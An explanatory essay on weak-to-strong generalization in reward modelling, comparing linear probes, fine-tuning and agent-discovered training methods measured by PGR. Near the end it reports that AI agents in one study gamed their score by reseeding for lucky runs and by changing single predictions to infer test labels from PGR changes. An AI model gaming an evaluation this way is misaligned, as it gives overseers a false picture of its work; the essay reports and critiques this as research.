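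A linear probe can use the same formula with the network frozen. Fitting it is an ordinary logistic regression on h₂ − h₁ without a constant. Fitting it on ground-truth labels gives lp(gt), and fitting it on the supervisor's predicted probabilities gives lp(weak), so adding the missing measurements to the 2023 experiment would have taken little extra work.

Kirin (2026), in *Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States*, points out a limit of such probes. Scoring the difference between two replies is the same as scoring each reply separately and subtracting, so a probe's success doesn't show that the model compares the replies internally. The probe also can't represent a rater who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, because no three scores fit that pattern. A fine-tuned reward model with the same final layer has the same restriction, so the restriction can't explain a difference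 between the two methods.

### Raising PGR without preference labels

With ordinary weak-to-strong training, PGR in reward modelling was usually around 10% and almost never exceeded 20%, even when the supervisor and student were fairly close in size.

Burns and colleagues tried to make the task more salient to the student before training it on weak labels. They first fine-tuned the pretrained model to predict the text of the conversations and replies, ignoring which replies people had preferred, a step they call generative fine-tuning. The idea came from an earlier finding that sentiment becomes prominent in a language model's activations after it trains on unlabelled online reviews.

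Generative fine-tuning raised PGR by about 10 to 20 percentage points, measured against a ceiling model that had the same extra training. PGR also improved when the supervisor had the extra training. Adding early stopping based on ground truth, which is not a usable method, brought PGR to about 30–40%, similar to the other tasks.

The student thus did better with the same kind of weak labels and no extra information about people's choices, so the initial 10% was a poor guide to what weak labels could achieve with this model. The extra accuracy did not necessarily all come from knowledge already present after pretraining. Some of the replies came from people or stronger models, and reading them may have taught the student something about good replies, a possible leak that Burns and colleagues acknowledge. The extra training also raised the accuracy of models trained on correct labels, but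 that would happen whether it taught the model something or only made existing knowledge easier to use.

Training a linear probe on ground-truth labels before and after generative fine-tuning would help show what the fine-tuning changed. If the probe was already accurate on the original model, the fine-tuning probably did little more than help the student use information it already had. If the probe's accuracy rose sharply, the fine-tuning made preferences easier to read from the activations, but this could reflect either new knowledge or better access to old knowledge.

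### What preference probes have found

Recent probes on other models give an idea of what such an experiment might find. Kirin fitted a linear probe to the activations of a looped transformer, which passes its activations through the same layers several times. The probe picked the preferred reply in about 61% of held-out pairs, and a small non-linear classifier did so in about 65%. An earlier version of the paper had reported 84.5% and 95.2% for the same model and data, which is a good reason to treat unusually high scores for preference probes with caution.

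In *Opening LLM Judges*, Mukherjee and Sitaram (2026) studied 50 open models as judges. Each judge saw a request and two answers in one prompt and chose the better answer. The researchers compared its choice with that of a probe trained on human labels. The table shows average accuracy for five of their eight sets of comparisons, with the judge's choice averaged over both orders of the answers. The length score measures how well answer length alone predicts which answer people preferred.

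| Comparisons | Length score | Judge's choice | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench 2 | 0.96 | 68.4% | 90.7% |
| LLMBar, adversarial part | 0.80 | 45.6% | 84.6% |
| Arena | 0.59 | 61.6% | 63.1% |
| PKU-Safe | 0.51 | 60.8% | 64.7% |
| HH-RLHF | 0.49 | 58.2% | 55.5% |

On the adversarial part of LLMBar, the worse answer is designed to look better. Always choosing the shorter answer scores 79.9% there, so the probe's 39-point lead may partly reflect length. After Mukherjee and Sitaram removed the effects of length, position and other surface features, the probe still scored 68.6%, compared with 50.7% for a probe trained on shuffled labels. The activations therefore held some information about quality that the judges' choices didn't reflect, but much less than the 39-point lead suggests.

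The probe's advantage varied with the length score. On HH-RLHF, a set of human preferences between chatbot replies where length did not help, the probe did slightly worse than the judge's own choice. Accuracy there may be low partly because raters disagreed, since the ground truth in these datasets is only what somebody preferred. Neither this result nor Kirin's gives much reason to expect that a linear probe would have found much hidden knowledge in the 2023 reward models, although those models and their data were different.

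Maiya, Liu and colleagues (2025) compared probes with fine-tuning on the same labels in *Improving Preference Extraction In LLMs By Identifying Latent Knowledge Through Classifying Probes*. They gave a model two items, such as two summaries, and asked which was better on some quality like coherence. They ran each question twice, ending once with "Choice 1" and once with "Choice 2" as the answer. They then subtracted the average activation for each ending and fitted the probe, a logistic regression, to the difference between the question's two activations.

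With 5,000 labelled examples, these probes outperformed both LoRA and full fine-tuning of Gemma 2, a family of open models from Google, at all three sizes tested. The margin was clear on judgements of text quality and narrower on commonsense reasoning. In the founding 2023 study, by contrast, ground-truth fine-tuning led the ground-truth probe by ten points on average. That study's 22 datasets included MCTACO, one of the commonsense datasets used to test these probes.

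Maiya and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning needed more labels because it adjusts many more parameters, and they expect it to overtake the probes with enough data. Their prompts may also have helped the probes by getting the model to represent the judgement in its activations. The two results are therefore compatible, and together they make it hard to predict which method would do better on reward modelling.

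The fine-tuned models in this comparison generated the number of the better choice, whereas a reward model scores each reply separately. They had also already been through instruction training, unlike the base models of 2023. On MT-Bench, a set of chat comparisons closer to reward modelling, the probes beat prompting, but the comparison with fine-tuning covered only the text-quality and commonsense tasks. A direct test would fit a linear score to a frozen base model and fine-tune the same base model as a reward model, using the same preference labels for both.

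### From 0.23 to 0.97 on chat preferences

In an April 2026 study by Wen and colleagues, AI agents raised the PGR from the human researchers' 0.23 to 0.97, which shows how much PGR can depend on the training method. The weak supervisor was Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat and the student was Qwen3-4B-Base. The agents, nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6, worked in parallel for five days (800 hours in total) and cost about $18,000. They shared findings and code, and received a PGR for every set of predictions they submitted.

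Wen and colleagues describe five of the agents' methods in detail:

| Method | PGR | Main idea |
|---|---|---|
| Unsupervised probe and random search | 0.93 | Favour examples where an unsupervised probe agrees with the weak label, then search for weights that give consistent answers |
| Corrected labels | 0.78 | Estimate when the supervisor is wrong and combine its labels with the strong model's own judgement |
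| Overlap density | 0.75 | Train on the half of the examples whose weak labels best fit the strong model's activations |
| Two-stage training | 0.68 | Start with the labels the supervisor is most confident about, then use all of them |
| Learnability | 0.62 | Soften the labels of examples that the model learns little from |

The first method starts by fitting a linear probe without labels. The probe is a direction in the strong model's activations that gives opposite answers when the two replies swap places. Such a direction can separate better replies from worse ones without showing which side is better, so the method picks the side that agrees with the weak labels most often. It then trains the student mainly on examples where the probe and the weak label agree. Finally, it tries small random changes to the student's weights and moves the weights towards those that make the student's answers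 more confident and less dependent on the order of the replies.

The label-correction method uses Bayes' rule. Suppose the strong model's own output gives reply A an 80% chance of being better, but the weak label says B. If the supervisor chooses B on 70% of the pairs where B is better and on 30% of those where A is better, the corrected probability of A is

(0.8 × 0.3) / (0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7) = 0.24 / 0.38 ≈ 63%

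The student then trains on a label that still favours A, but less strongly. If the supervisor were no better than a coin flip, the probability would stay at 80%. The method estimates the supervisor's error rates from the weak labels and the strong model's outputs, without ground truth. It repeats the correction twice, using the student's new predictions.

Overlap density also uses a probe on frozen activations. It favours an example if a probe trained on other examples predicts its weak label and its neighbours in the strong model's activations have the same label. This could easily select predictable mistakes, which are the ones students learn best. The method's success suggests that, on this dataset, the supervisor's correct labels were easier to predict than its mistakes. EleutherAI found no consistent gain from filtering weak labels with probes, so the method may depend heavily on the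 models and data, or on the other signals it combines with the probe.

### How far the methods carried over

Wen and colleagues tested two of the methods on new tasks, checking solutions to math and coding problems. They allowed themselves to adjust settings but not to change the methods. The best method worked on both tasks. The other worked on math but failed on coding. It relied on the strong model's answers from before training, which were much poorer on coding.

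The score of 0.97 needs some caution. The agents could submit as many predictions as they liked, so they learned about the test labels from their scores. Some trained models from many random starting points and kept whichever happened to score best. Some changed one prediction at a time and worked out the correct answer from the change in PGR. Wen and colleagues caught such tricks, but even honest selection among many methods favours those that happen to suit the test set. Part of the test data also came from RewardBench 2, where Mukherjee and Sitaram found that length predicts the preferred answer very well. Wen and colleagues tried to remove patterns that the agents could exploit, so it's unclear whether length helped them.

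Wen and colleagues also tried the label-correction method, which had scored 0.78, on preferences about helpfulness with Claude Sonnet 4 and Anthropic's production training system. The best version improved the result by 0.5 points, which was within the noise. The model's initial preferences between the replies were too weak to correct the labels. They suspect they failed to bring out what the model knew because they asked it only for a single-token answer, A or B. Letting it reason first might have worked better. They did not report a production test of the method that reached 0.97.

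### What a low PGR says about missing knowledge

On the chat data, the PGRs of 0.23 and 0.97 came from the same strong model, supervisor and preference data. Missing knowledge in the strong model therefore can't explain the lower score, unless most of the agents' gain came from what they learned about the test labels. The successful transfer to other tasks makes that unlikely, at least for the best method. The low score mainly showed that four methods that two people had tuned for a week weren't good enough.

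A high PGR is therefore stronger evidence than a low one. One good method can show that the weak labels and the strong model were enough to get close to the ceiling. When a method fails, the model could have lacked the knowledge, the labels could have obscured it, or the training could have been poor. Missing knowledge becomes more plausible after many varied attempts fail, but the failures of 2023 were far from enough to support that explanation. Bootstrapping had already improved the chess results, and generative fine-tuning had improved reward modelling.

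The agents needed ground-truth scores to know which methods worked, so a high PGR found this way also doesn't solve the practical problem of choosing a method to supervise a model on questions that nobody can check. The production result shows that a promising choice can fail.

Fitting a ground-truth probe to Qwen3-4B-Base on the same chat data would be an easy addition to this experiment. If the probe came close to the ceiling, that would be evidence, independent of the agents' long search, that the knowledge was present and readable when the human researchers got their 0.23. If it did poorly, the 0.97 would suggest that a linear probe can miss most of what training on weak labels can achieve.
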